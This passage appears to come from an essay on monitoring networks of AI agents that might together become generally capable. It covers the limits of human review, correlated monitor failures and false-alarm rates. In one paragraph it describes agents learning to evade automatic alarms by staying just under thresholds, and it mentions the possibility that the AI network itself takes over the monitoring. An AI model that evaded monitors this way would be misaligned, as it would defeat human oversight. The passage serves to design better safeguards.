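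Human approval would not close these channels for long. If agents sent a million messages a day and each took 30 seconds to check, reading them all would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. Overseers would have to rely on automatic alarms, which capable agents could learn to avoid. If an alarm went off at 1,000 transactions a minute, the agents could keep to 990. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers to be secret and to change, as in a financial audit. But this gives a lot of power to whoever runs the monitoring, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might take control of it.

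Having several layers helps only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses 20 per cent of dangerous events and their failures are independent, only 0.16 per cent get past all four. If all four use the same language model to identify dangerous events, they may all miss the same 20 per cent.

Using many separate monitors can also cause problems. Ko and Jin (2026), in *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*, imagine everyday objects equipped with AI that work together to respond to a depressed teenager who is being bullied. The objects can jointly detect a pattern that none could detect alone, but they can also raise false alarms until people stop trusting them, reach a deadlock and do nothing, or judge badly because someone has corrupted their information. A group of monitors watching a market could fail in the same ways.

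False alarms would be a particular problem because general networks would presumably be rare. If ten of 10,000 clusters of agents had become general, a detector that caught nine of them but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. Investigators could handle 109 cases if each took a day, but not if each required them to test every agent separately on a wide range of tasks.

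Even those error rates are invented, because no one has a tested detector. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures are not yet fully developed, and propose starting with prototypes in narrow, controllable markets. A useful test would be to hide a capable orchestrator among thousands of simulated agents and see whether a detector finds it. A detector that passed might still miss a network that had become general without an orchestrator.
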